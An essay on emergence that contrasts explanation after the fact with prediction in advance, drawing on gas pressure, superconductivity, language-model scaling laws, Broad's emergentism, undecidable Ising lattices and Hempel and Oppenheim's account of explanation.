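# Explaining emergent capabilities after the fact and predicting them in advance

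## What makes an emergent property unexpected or unexplainable

An emergent property is a property of a whole that arises from how its parts interact and that no part has alone. A single water molecule is not wet, and a single gold atom does not shine. Scientists use the term for flocks of birds, markets, brains and crystals. In recent years, many have also used it for neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots and image recognisers, which sometimes do things their builders did not foresee. Engineers have been surprised by bridges and computer networks in the same way for much longer.

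Often someone later works out why a surprising property appeared. This is an explanation after the fact, because the outcome was already known. A prediction in advance is a statement of what will happen, made before the person making it knows the outcome. People disagree about how much an explanation is worth without a prediction. Some count a good explanation as real understanding, while others suspect that anyone can tell a convincing story once they know what happened.

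Gas pressure is a useful place to start because nothing about it is mysterious. Take a cubic box with sides of length d, holding N molecules of mass m, and ignore collisions between the molecules. A molecule that moves towards one wall at speed v bounces back at the same speed, which gives the wall a momentum of 2mv. It crosses the box and returns after a time 2d/v. Divide the one by the other, and the average push on the wall from this molecule is mv²/d. Now add up the pushes of all N molecules, divide by the area of the wall, and allow for the fact that the molecules fly about in three directions and not just one. The result is

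P = N m ⟨v²⟩ / 3V

where P is the pressure, V the volume of the box and ⟨v²⟩ the average of the squared speeds. No molecule has a pressure. One molecule gives the wall a tap now and then, and the steady push exists only because there are so many. Yet the formula contains nothing except the molecules, their motion and the box, so anyone who knows those can state the pressure in a tank before filling it.

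### Foreseeing a property and deriving it

Many writers would not call gas pressure emergent. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a survey of the idea from physics to sociology, quotes the biologist Ernst Mayr, for whom emergent properties "could not have been predicted from a knowledge of the lower-level components". McKenzie defines emergence by novelty alone, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack, and treats unpredictability as optional. That seems the better choice, because "could not have been predicted" conflates whether anyone foresaw the property with whether anyone can derive it from the parts and their interactions.

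A property is unexpected to a particular group of people if they did not foresee it with the knowledge they had at the time. McKenzie calls surprise a subjective criterion because one person may be surprised where another is not. In 1662, Robert Boyle published his rule that squeezing a gas into half the space doubles its pressure, which he had found by measurement. Daniel Bernoulli derived the rule from moving particles in 1738. An engineer today can calculate the pressure in a new tank using knowledge that Boyle did not have when he began measuring the same gas.

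A property is unexplainable if nobody could derive it from the parts and their interactions, even with complete knowledge of both. Whether a property is unexplainable therefore doesn't change as people learn more. If the pressure of a gas follows from the motion of its molecules now, it also did in 1662, when nobody could show it.

The online notebook entry *Emergent Properties*, which a self-declared reductionist began in the late 1990s, traces the confusion to the verb "predict". It can mean either to foresee or to deduce, and people can deduce something they have known about for centuries. The entry gives foresight little weight because scientists usually invent a theory of the parts to explain something they have already seen in the whole, so whether anyone foresaw it depends on what they happened to notice first. This is a fair description of how much of physics developed, but it isn't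 obviously a reason to ignore the order of events, which matters a great deal to people who think a theory must earn trust by predicting something new.

Whether a property can be derived from the parts also depends on what counts as knowing the parts. Someone who knows the mass and speed of every molecule in a gas, but not that molecules bounce off the container's walls, cannot derive the pressure. If a derivation may use only facts about each part taken alone, almost every property of a whole is underivable, and the claim that a property is underivable is trivial. The claim is interesting only if the derivation may also use the interactions. A property that still could not be derived would refute the idea that wholes can always be explained by their parts and how they interact. But *Emergent Properties* adds that nobody could establish that a property is underivable. People can report only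 that attempts so far have failed, and a later derivation could still show that the property is explainable.

### How systems engineers draw the line

Systems engineers, who design things with many interacting parts, such as aircraft and power grids, make much the same distinction for practical reasons. Adcock, Jackson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unexpected property in *Emergence*, an article in the profession's online reference work, the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge. Designers could have predicted the first kind but did not consider it because their information was incomplete. Nobody can derive the second kind from the behaviour of the components.

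Designers could have predicted some of the emergent properties that surprise them. For example, two computer networks might each have a sensible rule for sending traffic around a fault. If someone connects them and a cable then fails, the networks could start passing the same traffic back and forth endlessly. An engineer could have derived this loop beforehand from the two rules, but nobody had considered them together. Adcock and colleagues expect many surprises of this kind wherever people connect systems that others designed to run independently.

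Designers can deal with a property they overlooked by repeatedly simulating, building, testing and changing the design, so that they find it in testing rather than in service. This does not work for an underivable property, because even if engineers observe it, they have nothing to change if they cannot relate it to any choice in the design. Adcock and colleagues report that this is why many engineers find the idea of limited use.

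The term "strong emergence" can mislead because engineers and philosophers use it differently. The article includes a scheme from the social scientist Scott Page with three grades of emergence. Engineers can predict "simple" emergence, such as the controlled flight of an aircraft, which needs the wings, the engines and the control system together. They expect "weak" emergence and allow for it in the design, although they can't work out its exact amount from knowledge of the components. "Strong" emergence is unexpected, and nobody sees it until it appears in a simulation, a test or an accident. Philosophers use "strong emergence" to mean emergence that no knowledge of the parts could explain, even in principle. If an engineer traced the looping traffic to its cause within an hour, it would still have been strong emergence in the engineers' sense but not in the philosophers', so "unexpected"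 is the safer word for the engineers' kind.

Whether a property is unexpected also depends on a profession's experience. Adcock and colleagues cite their co-author Duane Hybertson, a systems engineer, for the view that it is virtually impossible to know what will emerge from a new type of system. Engineers learn to predict this by building several systems of the same type, using them in different places and recording what happens. On this account, engineers base later forecasts on their explanations of earlier surprises.

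### Unpredictable in practice and in principle

A property can follow from the parts of a system and still be impossible to predict in practice. The usual example, which Adcock and colleagues also give, is the weather. It is predictable in theory, but in practice it can't be predicted beyond a certain accuracy because the atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small errors grow exponentially. Suppose an error in today's measurements doubles every two days. After twenty days, it is about a thousand times larger. Making the measurements a thousand times more precise would therefore extend the forecast by only twenty days, and extending it by another twenty would take another thousandfold improvement. This limit comes from imprecise measurements and involves no new law of nature.

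The number of parts in a system is a poor guide to how predictable the whole will be. A tank of gas has far too many molecules for anyone to follow, but its pressure is still predictable because it is an average over an enormous number of impacts, and the peculiarities of any one molecule barely affect it. The atmosphere is harder to predict because a small difference today can become a different storm later.

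Unpredictability in principle is a much stronger claim than unpredictability in practice. McKenzie notes that writers on emergence slide between "difficult to predict", "almost impossible to predict" and "possible in principle, but impossible in practice", which are different claims. Adcock and colleagues make the stronger claim about consciousness, stating that it cannot be deduced from the physiology of the brain. Nobody has deduced it so far, but failed attempts do not settle whether it can be done.

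### Superconductivity, explained once and still unexplained

Two cases from physics show that whether a property is unexpected is a separate question from whether it can be explained. A superconductor is a material that, below a certain temperature, carries electric current with no resistance and expels magnetic fields. Superconductivity is emergent because a bulk piece of the metal niobium superconducts when cold enough, while a few niobium atoms do not.

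Physicists discovered superconductivity in 1911, when they cooled mercury to 4.2 kelvin, just above absolute zero. Nobody had predicted it, and nobody could have derived it, because quantum mechanics did not exist yet. By the late 1920s physicists had the laws that govern electrons and atomic nuclei, but they could not explain superconductivity from those laws until 1957, when John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published what is now called BCS theory.

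In outline, superconductivity occurs when electrons in a metal form pairs despite repelling one another. A moving electron pulls the positively charged ions near it slightly inward. The ions are heavy and spring back slowly, so the electron briefly leaves behind a region of extra positive charge, which attracts a second electron. At low temperatures, this weak, delayed attraction is enough to bind electrons into pairs. The pairs settle into one shared state, and the small collisions that cause ordinary resistance no longer have enough energy to disturb it.

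McKenzie considers the BCS theory a model case of understanding after the fact. Its creators already knew of superconductivity and were guided by decades of experiments on it, rather than deriving it from a list of particles and forces. He thinks this is the usual order, since experimenters discovered most new states of matter without any prediction, even though theorists already knew the relevant laws. Theorists did predict Bose–Einstein condensates in thin gases (a state in which very cold atoms behave as one) and topological insulators (materials that conduct only at their surface). But they used simplified models, and no one in any of his examples started from the full description of a material with a particular chemical composition.

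By 1973 the highest known temperature for superconductivity was about 22 kelvin, and it stayed there for more than a decade. Specialists thought that oxygen and magnetism both worked against superconductivity, so metal oxides seemed unpromising. Georg Bednorz and Alexander Müller tried them anyway, and in 1986 they reported superconductivity at 35 kelvin in a copper oxide. Within a year another group had reached 93 kelvin with a related compound. The ion vibrations in BCS theory cannot by themselves explain superconductivity at such high temperatures.

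Forty years later physicists have no agreed theory of these copper oxides, or cuprates. Bathinda (2026), in *40 years of cuprate high-Tc superconductors*, describes three schools:

- One holds that fluctuations in the magnetism of the electrons bind the pairs, much as the vibrating ions do in BCS. The difficulty is that these fluctuations come from the same electrons that are pairing up, so the glue ought to weaken as more of them pair.
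- Another holds that repulsion alone is enough, provided the two electrons of a pair arrange themselves in the right pattern. A clear picture of how this works exists only for weak repulsion, and in the cuprates the repulsion is not weak.
- The third relies on superexchange, a magnetic coupling that draws electrons of opposite spin onto neighbouring sites.

In 2022, the superexchange school seemed close to being proved right. An experiment led by J. C. Séamus Davis at Oxford measured how the density of electron pairs varied across one crystal with the energy needed to move a charge between copper and oxygen. The density fell as the energy rose, at about the rate that theorists had calculated the year before. "I hope I have solved it," Davis told Quanta Magazine (2022). Bathinda calls the result an important step but leaves open whether the field accepts it as the solution. His main objection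 is that neither superexchange nor repulsion, as physicists now formulate them, explains why, across several families of superconductor, the temperature at which superconductivity sets in rises in proportion to the part of the material's ordinary resistance that grows linearly with temperature. Bathinda has firm views, and other physicists may not share his test for a solved problem. But other experimental work also leaves the argument open. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists may have found the key to one of quantum physics’ biggest* describes an experiment by a Bristol-led team that ties pairing to magnetic fluctuations, the idea of a rival school. The team studied a cuprate with added electrons, so the result does not explain the cuprates that superconduct at the highest temperatures, which have electrons missing instead.

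The 1957 theory of superconductivity did not let physicists work out directly which materials would superconduct. According to *Large Language Models for Superconductor Discovery* (2025), the search has relied on rules of thumb and trial and error because there is no universal predictive theory. Computation has helped at extreme pressures. *Superconductor discovery in the emerging paradigm of Materials Informatics* (2025) reports that researchers have predicted thousands of superconductors under these conditions, and that experimenters have since made and measured a few dozen.

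### Terms for language models

Language models provide an example of the remaining combination, a property that people can forecast but cannot explain. A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text comes next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, adjustable numbers of which a large model has billions. To set them during training, a computer runs the model on a great deal of text, compares its estimates with what came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the estimates.

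Training a language model lowers its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct piece, averaged over the text. A model that gives the correct piece a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 at that point, and one that gives it a probability of one tenth has a loss of 2.30.

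A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved during training, so researchers can later examine the model as it was at that point. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting values of the parameters. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce somewhat different models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

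A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's loss or score to its size, its data or the computing power spent on it. A common form for the loss is

loss = E + A / N^α

where N is now the number of parameters, and E, A and α are constants that researchers fit to models they have already trained. E is a floor that no increase in size gets below. If α is 0.3, say, every tenfold increase in N roughly halves the distance to the floor. So researchers can train a handful of small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a much larger one before they train it. Why the curve has this shape is less clear. Theorists have offered several accounts, none of them settled, and the fit itself involves no derivation from the parameters and how they interact. Nor does a forecast of the loss say directly which tasks a model will manage, which is why reported jumps in ability are a separate dispute.

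### Four combinations and four positions

| | Explained from the parts and their interactions | No agreed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseen** | Pressure in a new gas tank: engineers calculate it before anyone fills the tank | Loss of a larger language model: researchers estimate it from a scaling law fitted to smaller ones |
| **Not foreseen** | Superconductivity in metals such as mercury: found in 1911, explained in 1957 | Superconductivity in cuprates: found in 1986, still in dispute in 2026 |

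The right-hand column holds what nobody has explained yet, which is not the same as what nobody could explain. Superconductivity in mercury sat in the bottom right-hand corner for 46 years before it moved to the left, and all three schools of cuprate theory are trying to move their own case the same way. What such a move is worth depends on how explaining relates to predicting, and on that there are four main positions:

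- Some emergent properties escape explanation even afterwards, because no knowledge of the parts would be enough (strong emergence, as philosophers mean it).
- Explaining and predicting are the same argument, so an account that really explains an event would have predicted it, had anyone possessed it in time.
- Explanation can succeed where prediction could not, for instance where a property follows from the parts but people can find it only by working through or simulating the whole process (weak emergence, again in the philosophers' sense).
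- An explanation made afterwards deserves little trust until it has predicted something new.

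## The view that some properties cannot be explained even afterwards

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad made the classic case for unexplainable properties in *The mind and its place in nature* (1925). He called a property of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how the whole's components are arranged and how they behave alone or in other wholes.

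Broad knew that facts about each part taken alone are never enough to predict how the whole will behave. Suppose two taps each fill a tank at a known rate. Together they may deliver less than the sum of the two rates, because both may draw on the same pipe and so run slower. To predict the total, one also needs a law for combining the separate effects, and people learn such laws by observing other wholes. For forces and motions, they have found one that holds everywhere. Someone who has never seen a clock can therefore predict how it will run if he knows how it is put together and has studied springs and wheels elsewhere.

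Chemistry in 1925 had no such law, as far as Broad could tell. A chemist could learn the properties of silver chloride only by examining it, not by studying silver, chlorine and all their other compounds. Broad saw nothing magical in this, because silver and chlorine combined in this way always have the same properties, and a chemist who has examined one sample can predict the next. So a property can be predictable once someone has observed it and still be unexplainable in Broad's sense, because it cannot be deduced from anything more general.

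### The archangel and the smell of ammonia

People might fail to deduce a property only because they are bad at mathematics or can't see atoms. To rule this out, Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and see the structure of atoms. If chemical properties are emergent, even the archangel could not predict those of silver chloride without observing a sample.

Suppose instead that chemical properties are not emergent, and that every atom consists of charged particles that obey one set of laws. Broad holds that the archangel could then deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen combine when an electric discharge passes through a mixture of them, that the resulting compound, ammonia, has three hydrogen atoms to each nitrogen atom, and that it dissolves readily in water. The archangel could also work out what ammonia does to the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it.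 But he could not know that these changes come with a smell, let alone that particular pungent smell, unless he had smelled it or someone had told him.

Broad was much surer of his claim about smell than of his claim about chemistry. He admitted that apparent emergence within the physical world may come from "our imperfect knowledge of microscopic structure" or our weakness at mathematics, but he made no such concession about smells and colours.

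### What quantum mechanics did to the chemical cases

The concession was wise, because in 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms bond. They calculated the energy of the pair at different distances and found that, if their two electrons have opposite spins, the energy falls as the atoms approach and reaches a minimum at a certain separation. The atoms are bonded there because pulling them apart takes energy. Chemists already knew that hydrogen atoms pair up, so this was an explanation after the fact, but it explained a case of chemical combination, which Broad had offered as the most plausible example of something that might have no explanation. Hendry's *The Physicists, the Chemists and the Pragmatics of Explanation* quotes Paul Dirac's 1929 claim that physicists had the laws underlying "the whole of chemistry".

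Broad was the last major figure in a line of thinkers, now known as the British emergentists, that began with John Stuart Mill in 1843. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that science, not philosophical criticism, brought the movement down. "It went wrong for deep empirical reasons", he wrote in a passage reproduced in ISSS's *British Emergentism, Rise and Fall (McLaughlin)*, and he attributed its fall mainly to quantum mechanics.

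Hilbert and Sartenaer (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, dispute this history. They found no sign that anyone at the time saw quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism. Several scientists welcomed it as support, and Niels Bohr, who helped found quantum mechanics, called life "an elementary fact that cannot be explained". They think philosophers' objections ended the movement. Stephen Pepper argued in 1926 that if the parts fully determine an emergent property, it is nothing over and above them, and if they don't, emergentism becomes dualism. Others complained that emergentists gave no reason to believe in limits to explanation and simply told people to accept them, as Samuel Alexander had when he recommended "natural piety".

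On the evidence they present, Hilbert and Sartenaer have the stronger argument about why philosophers dropped the doctrine. That question is separate from whether its best example survived, though, and they do not challenge McLaughlin's verdict that the doctrine is false.

Whether quantum mechanics can fully explain molecular structure is still in dispute. Ethanol and dimethyl ether are isomers, which means their molecules contain the same atoms (two carbons, six hydrogens and one oxygen) joined differently. At room temperature ethanol is a liquid and dimethyl ether is a gas. A quantum mechanical description of a molecule starts from its Hamiltonian, the expression for its total energy, which depends only on which particles are present and how they attract and repel one another. Scerri (2024) points out in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry’s Views on Molecular Structure* that isomers therefore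 have the same Hamiltonian, so a strict calculation gives the same results for all of them. Chemists get round this by assuming definite positions for the atomic nuclei before they start, on the ground that nuclei are far heavier than electrons. This works well, but it assumes some of the structure that one might have hoped to derive.

Robin Hendry, a philosopher of chemistry, concludes that molecular structure is strongly emergent and helps determine how the electrons behave. The strict quantum calculation gives a superposition, a blend of all the possible structures, while chemists observe one definite structure. Seifert and Alexander Franklin reply that the same mismatch occurs throughout quantum mechanics, where physicists call it the measurement problem, so it may not be specific to molecules (Seifert 2022, *Open questions on emergence in chemistry*). *The strong emergence of molecular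 structure* adds that even if the quantum description is not enough to determine what the electrons do next, it doesn't follow that the chemical structure determines it.

A claim that a property cannot be explained can easily reflect only the limits of current theories. In 1925, no general law of chemical combination was known, but anyone who concluded that none existed would have found that claim hard to defend within two years, because of quantum mechanics. This doesn't refute every claim of unexplainability, though. Quantum mechanics improved people's knowledge of particles, whereas Broad denied that his archangel could deduce the smell of ammonia even with perfect knowledge of particles.

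### Consciousness as the remaining candidate

The philosopher David Chalmers defends what is left of Broad's position. In *Varieties of Emergence* he uses "strong emergence" in the philosophers' sense. The Map's essay *The Strong Emergence of Consciousness*, which shares his view, quotes him as writing in 2006 that there is "exactly one clear case" of strong emergence, consciousness.

Consciousness may resist explanation even though chemical bonding has been explained. A chemical bond is a matter of what atoms do, so a full account of how the particles move explains it. The smell of ammonia seems to need a different kind of explanation, because a person could know everything that the nerves do and still wonder why ammonia smells like that, or smells of anything. McLaughlin holds that no mental property is emergent if it can be defined by what it does. By that test, the ability to tell ammonia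 from water by smell is not emergent, and Broad could agree. The disagreement is over whether experience is anything more than such abilities.

### Anderson's weaker claim

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that everything, minds included, obeys the same fundamental laws. But he disagreed with many physicists about what follows, writing that the ability to reduce everything to simple laws "does not imply the ability to start from those laws and reconstruct the universe". New properties appear at each level of complexity, and understanding them takes research that Anderson considered as fundamental as any other. People often cite him to support the view that some properties cannot be explained, but his argument is about reconstruction from laws.

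Anderson's main illustration was broken symmetry. The laws that govern the atoms in a piece of iron favour no direction in space, yet an iron magnet points one way. A physicist who has seen a magnet can trace this to atoms lining up with their neighbours, but one who knew only the laws might never think to look for it. Superconductivity, too, was observed first and explained later. Anderson's argument therefore casts doubt on predicting such properties in advance, but mostly not on explaining them afterwards.

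### A proof that some properties have no derivation

Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, read Anderson as making a stronger claim about infinite systems, found his examples "largely speculative", and set out to prove the claim instead. They used the Ising lattice, a simple model of a magnet. It is an endless grid of spins, each of which is either 0 or 1 and interacts only with its nearest neighbours. Its energy is

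H = Σ c_xy s_x s_y + Σ M_x s_x

where s_x is the state of the spin at position x, c_xy the strength of the interaction between neighbours x and y, and M_x an outside magnetic field at x. The interactions repeat across the grid like a wallpaper pattern, so a short list of numbers describes them all. The question is what proportion of the spins are 1 when the energy is as low as possible. This proportion is the magnetisation, about as ordinary a large-scale property as physics has.

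The lowest-energy arrangement of a set of spins can encode a logical operation. For example, two spins with energy s₁ + s₂ − 2s₁s₂ have energy 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. If an outside field holds the first spin at 1, the energy is lowest when the second is also 1, so the pair acts as a wire that copies a bit. Gu and colleagues showed how to design larger blocks of spins that carry out any logical operation in the same way.

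They then tiled the grid with such blocks so that each layer is one time step of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update together by the same rule, each from its own state and its neighbours' states. Some automata can run any program that a computer can. An outside field along the edge of the grid sets the starting row, which holds the program and its input. The lowest-energy arrangement of the whole grid is then a complete record of the run.

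Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that applies it to its own code, then runs for ever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs for ever". Either answer would be wrong, so the method cannot exist.

To link this to the magnetisation, Gu and colleagues added "magnifier" blocks, whose spins are all 1 or all 0 depending on the cell that feeds them, and made the blocks large enough to outweigh everything else in the lattice. The magnetisation then depends on how many cells are 1 over the whole run, which depends on how the program turns out. No general method for calculating the magnetisation can exist, because it would answer questions that Turing showed no general method can answer. It also follows that for at least one lattice, nobody can prove what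 the magnetisation is. If a proof always existed, one could find it by listing all possible proofs and checking each in turn, which would be a general method.

Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf proved a similar result for quantum systems in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015). The spectral gap is the energy difference between a material's lowest state and the next one up, and it determines much of the material's behavior at low temperatures. No general method can determine whether a system has a gap, and for any consistent set of mathematical axioms there are systems for which neither the presence nor the absence of a gap can be proved from those axioms.

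These are the strongest known cases of unexplainability, because they rest on proofs and not on failed attempts. They are also odd, because the interactions and the field at the edge completely determine the magnetisation, with no new law or force, and only the derivation is missing. Many Ising lattices are soluble. Gu and colleagues designed theirs to be insoluble, though they suggest that some famous unsolved lattices may be unsolved for the same reason.

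### What this means for finite machines

The proofs apply only to infinite systems. For finite systems, the calculation is possible in principle but can be very difficult. A finite lattice of N spins has 2^N arrangements, so one could calculate the energy of each and pick the lowest. With 100 spins, a computer that checked a billion arrangements a second would need about 40 trillion years. *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012) connects the undecidable properties of infinite lattices with NP-complete properties of finite ones, for which no known method stays fast as the lattice grows.

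Gu and colleagues reply that physicists can't do without infinite systems even when they study real ones. Phase transitions, such as the sudden onset of magnetism, do strictly exist only in infinite systems. But *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) describes how the magnetisation of a finite lattice changes smoothly as the external magnetic field passes through zero, and how this change gets steeper as the lattice gets larger. The infinite lattice is useful because large finite ones come close to it.

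For the undecidable lattices, however, the proof does have a consequence for finite systems. Someone could calculate the magnetisation for a thousand spins, then a million, then a billion, and still not know whether a larger lattice will break the pattern, because a program that has run for a billion steps may stop at the next. There can be no general rule for how large is large enough, because such a rule would provide the method that the proof rules out. So small systems can be an unreliable guide to larger ones even when one knows every interaction. Someone who has the larger finite system can still calculate its behaviour, so this limits prediction from small cases but not explanation afterwards.

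*Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology* sets out an emergentist view on which irreducible things arise at higher levels, and it counts digital computers among the systems with such levels. This raises the possibility that a capability of an engineered system could be unexplainable in the philosophers' sense. However, an engineer who knows a computer's circuits and the pattern of charges in its memory can deduce which transistors will switch, so Broad would have classed the computer with the clock. One might argue that the higher level still governs the lower, because the program determines which transistors switch, but the program is itself that pattern of charges.

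None of the grounds above transfers easily to a neural network either. Chalmers's argument concerns experience, and a capability is something a system does. If a network had experiences, they might be strongly emergent even if its skill at arithmetic was not. The undecidability proofs assume unlimited space, and a network runs on a finite machine. A language model processes each piece of text through a long but finite series of multiplications and additions. Anyone with the parameters, the input and the seed could repeat the arithmetic and get the same output, which would then be derived from the parts and their interactions. It is harder to say whether billions of multiplications amount to an explanation that a person can use, but that question is separate from strong emergence.

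## The view that explaining and predicting are the same argument

Calculating a network's output from its parameters and input takes the same arithmetic whether or not the network has already run. The calculation predicts the output if it is done before the run and explains it if it is done after. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, the philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) thought that explanation and prediction are related in this way throughout science. Their paper slowly became the standard account of explanation. *The First Decade (1948-57)* records only one major critical article about the paper in those ten years.

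### The schema and its four conditions

One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then climbs quickly. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and the mercury sinks into the extra room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does.

Some of the statements in this explanation describe particular circumstances, such as that the tube is made of glass and that it is now in hot water. The others are general laws about how much glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Anyone who accepts all of them must also accept that the mercury first drops and then rises. Hempel and Oppenheim's general pattern is

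C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ + L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ → E

where the Cs are antecedent conditions (circumstances that hold before the event or at the same time), the Ls are general laws, E is a sentence describing the event, and the arrow stands for logical deduction. They set four conditions for a sound explanation:

1. E must follow logically from the premises.
2. The premises must include general laws, and the deduction must need them.
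3. It must be possible, at least in principle, to test the premises by observation or experiment.
4. The premises must be true.

Under the fourth condition, an argument with a false premise was never an explanation, even if scientists had good evidence for it when they accepted it. The second and third conditions rule out the "vital force" that some biologists used to explain life, because its proponents had no laws describing it and no way to test such laws. Gravitational fields are invisible too, but physicists have laws for their strength and ways to test them.

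None of the four conditions depends on when anyone learns that the event happened. People explain the event if they find the premises after learning that it happened, and predict it if they derive it from the premises before it occurs. Hempel and Oppenheim call this difference "pragmatic", meaning that it concerns the people who use the argument rather than the argument itself. An explanation is therefore fully adequate only if someone who had its premises in time could have used them to predict the event. Hempel and Oppenheim thought this was why explanations matter, because people can learn from an event only if what they learn helps them anticipate or control other events.

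### Why a burst tyre does not explain a crash

Most everyday explanations fail this test. Suppose someone says a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone, since many cars stay upright when a tyre bursts. Hempel and Oppenheim point out that the explanation contains no laws and too few of the conditions needed for a prediction.

A complete version would need the car's speed and shape, the state of the road, and how the driver steered. It would also need laws of motion that imply that a car in this state rolls over. In a simple model, a car on level ground begins to tip when its sideways acceleration exceeds gw/2h, where g is the acceleration of free fall, w the distance between the left and right wheels, and h the height of the centre of gravity. If w is 1.5 metres and h is 0.5 metres, the threshold is 1.5g. Ordinary tyres usually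 slide before the car reaches that, so the explanation probably needs a further condition, such as a bare wheel rim digging into the road. The burst tyre is still part of the explanation, but the speaker left out most of what is needed to derive the rollover.

An incomplete explanation is harmless when anyone can supply the missing part, as when someone says that a lump of sugar disappeared because it was in hot tea. Other explanations are incomplete because nobody knows the missing part, as when a critic traces the oddities of an artist's work to a neurosis. Hempel and Oppenheim allow that such a claim may report a real correlation and suggest where to look next. Hempel's 1965 essay *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* compares a causal claim without definite conditions and laws to a note about a treasure "hidden somewhere", which becomes more useful as it narrows down the place.

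The 1948 paper also warns about explanations that people construct once they know the outcome, using an example it credits to the sociologist Edgar Zilsel. Someone who knows that the people of a town lost heart after long bombing can easily explain why, but could have explained just as convincingly why they became defiant. Hempel and Oppenheim accept looking for causes afterwards, but they want testable assumptions and laws that connect those assumptions to the result. In this example, the laws would have to state the conditions under which bombing weakens or strengthens morale.

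### Emergence relative to a theory

In the second part of the paper, Hempel and Oppenheim apply this account to emergence, using several ideas from their friend Kurt Grelling. They set aside properties that are merely unexpected and argue that nobody can meaningfully call a property unexplainable without first specifying three things.

The first is what counts as a part. The volume of a brick wall may be the sum of the volumes of its bricks, but not of its molecules. One must also specify which facts about the parts a derivation may use. Grelling noticed that if it may use every fact, nothing is emergent, because one of the facts about hydrogen is that it forms a transparent liquid with oxygen. But facts about each part alone are too few, as with Broad's taps. They don't determine the voltage of two 1.5-volt batteries together, which is 3 volts if the batteries are connected end to end and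 1.5 volts if they are connected side by side.

Finally, one must specify the available theory. On their definition, a property is emergent relative to a theory T, a way of dividing the object into parts, and a class G of attributes if nobody can use T to deduce the property from a description of the parts in terms of G.

One of their cases is sarco-lactic acid, a form of lactic acid found in muscle. A solution of it rotates the plane in which polarised light vibrates. A chemist cannot deduce this just from knowing that each molecule has three carbon atoms, six hydrogens and three oxygens. The chemist also has to know how the atoms are joined, and in particular that one carbon atom is bonded to four different groups. These groups can be arranged around it in two ways, which are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand.

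The chemist then needs a law that connects such an asymmetric carbon atom with the rotation of light. Jacobus van 't Hoff and Joseph Le Bel independently proposed the connection in 1874. For rotation to occur, the solution must also contain more of one mirror form than the other, because the rotations cancel in an equal mixture. So the rotation was emergent relative to the chemistry of 1870 but not relative to a chemistry that includes the law, although the acid's behavior never changed. Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that emergence is "not an ontological trait inherent in some phenomena" but a sign of how much people know at a given time.

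They also reject the weaker claim that nobody can predict a new kind of property before someone has observed it. In 1871, Dmitri Mendeleev used regularities among the known elements to predict an unknown one, along with several of its properties and those of some of its compounds. Chemists discovered the element, germanium, in 1886. This counts against Broad's claim that chemists can learn a compound's properties only by examining that compound.

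The definition does not settle the argument about consciousness. Someone who agrees with Broad could let T be the complete and true physics, whatever that turns out to be, and claim that the smell of ammonia is emergent even relative to that. Hempel and Oppenheim thought that belief in permanent mysteries discouraged research. They may be right, but that doesn't show that the belief is false.

### Explanations that seem unable to predict

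In *Aspects*, Hempel divides the thesis into two claims, both of which critics had attacked. The first is that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and the second is that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

The philosopher Michael Scriven attacked the first in 1959 with the case of paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis. Doctors explain a patient's paresis by his earlier syphilis. But according to Salmon's history of the debate, *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, only about a quarter of untreated patients develop it. A doctor who knew only that a patient had untreated syphilis should therefore have predicted that he would not get paresis. So the explanation seems good, although it would have supported the wrong prediction.

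Hempel replies that syphilis alone does not explain the paresis, because paresis so seldom follows it. A condition that an event requires is not enough to explain the event. For example, only people who buy a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but buying a ticket doesn't explain why a man won.

He uses skin cancer to describe what a fuller explanation might look like. Strong ultraviolet radiation gives some people skin cancer but not most. Suppose that some people are radiation-sensitive, and that sensitive people always develop cancer after enough exposure. A patient's exposure and sensitivity would together entail the cancer. There may be no way to tell that a patient is sensitive until the cancer appears, which is itself evidence that he was. Hempel calls an explanation "self-evidencing" if the event it explains is an indispensable part of the evidence for one of its premises. He denies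 that this is circular, because the explanation isn't supposed to prove that the event happened, which is already known.

Hempel uses the same idea to answer another of Scriven's cases. Suppose investigators blame metal fatigue for the collapse of a bridge. They have found signs of fatigue and ruled out an excessive load and outside damage, but only the collapse shows them that the fatigue was severe enough, so they could not have used this explanation to predict it. Hempel replies that his claim is conditional. He claims only that they could have predicted the collapse if they had known how severe the fatigue was, even though they had no way of knowing.

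Hempel is right about the logic, but his reply makes the first claim very easy to satisfy. Anyone can turn a vague explanation into a valid deduction by adding that the cause was strong enough to produce the effect. The added premise is useful only if other evidence supports it, such as a measurement of the cracks in the steel. Hempel accepts that self-evidencing explanations may be poorly supported, but points out that some are not. Astronomers infer that a star's atmosphere contains hydrogen from dark lines in its spectrum, and then use the hydrogen to explain the lines. They have no other evidence of hydrogen in that star, but they have run many other tests of the theory that connects hydrogen to those lines.

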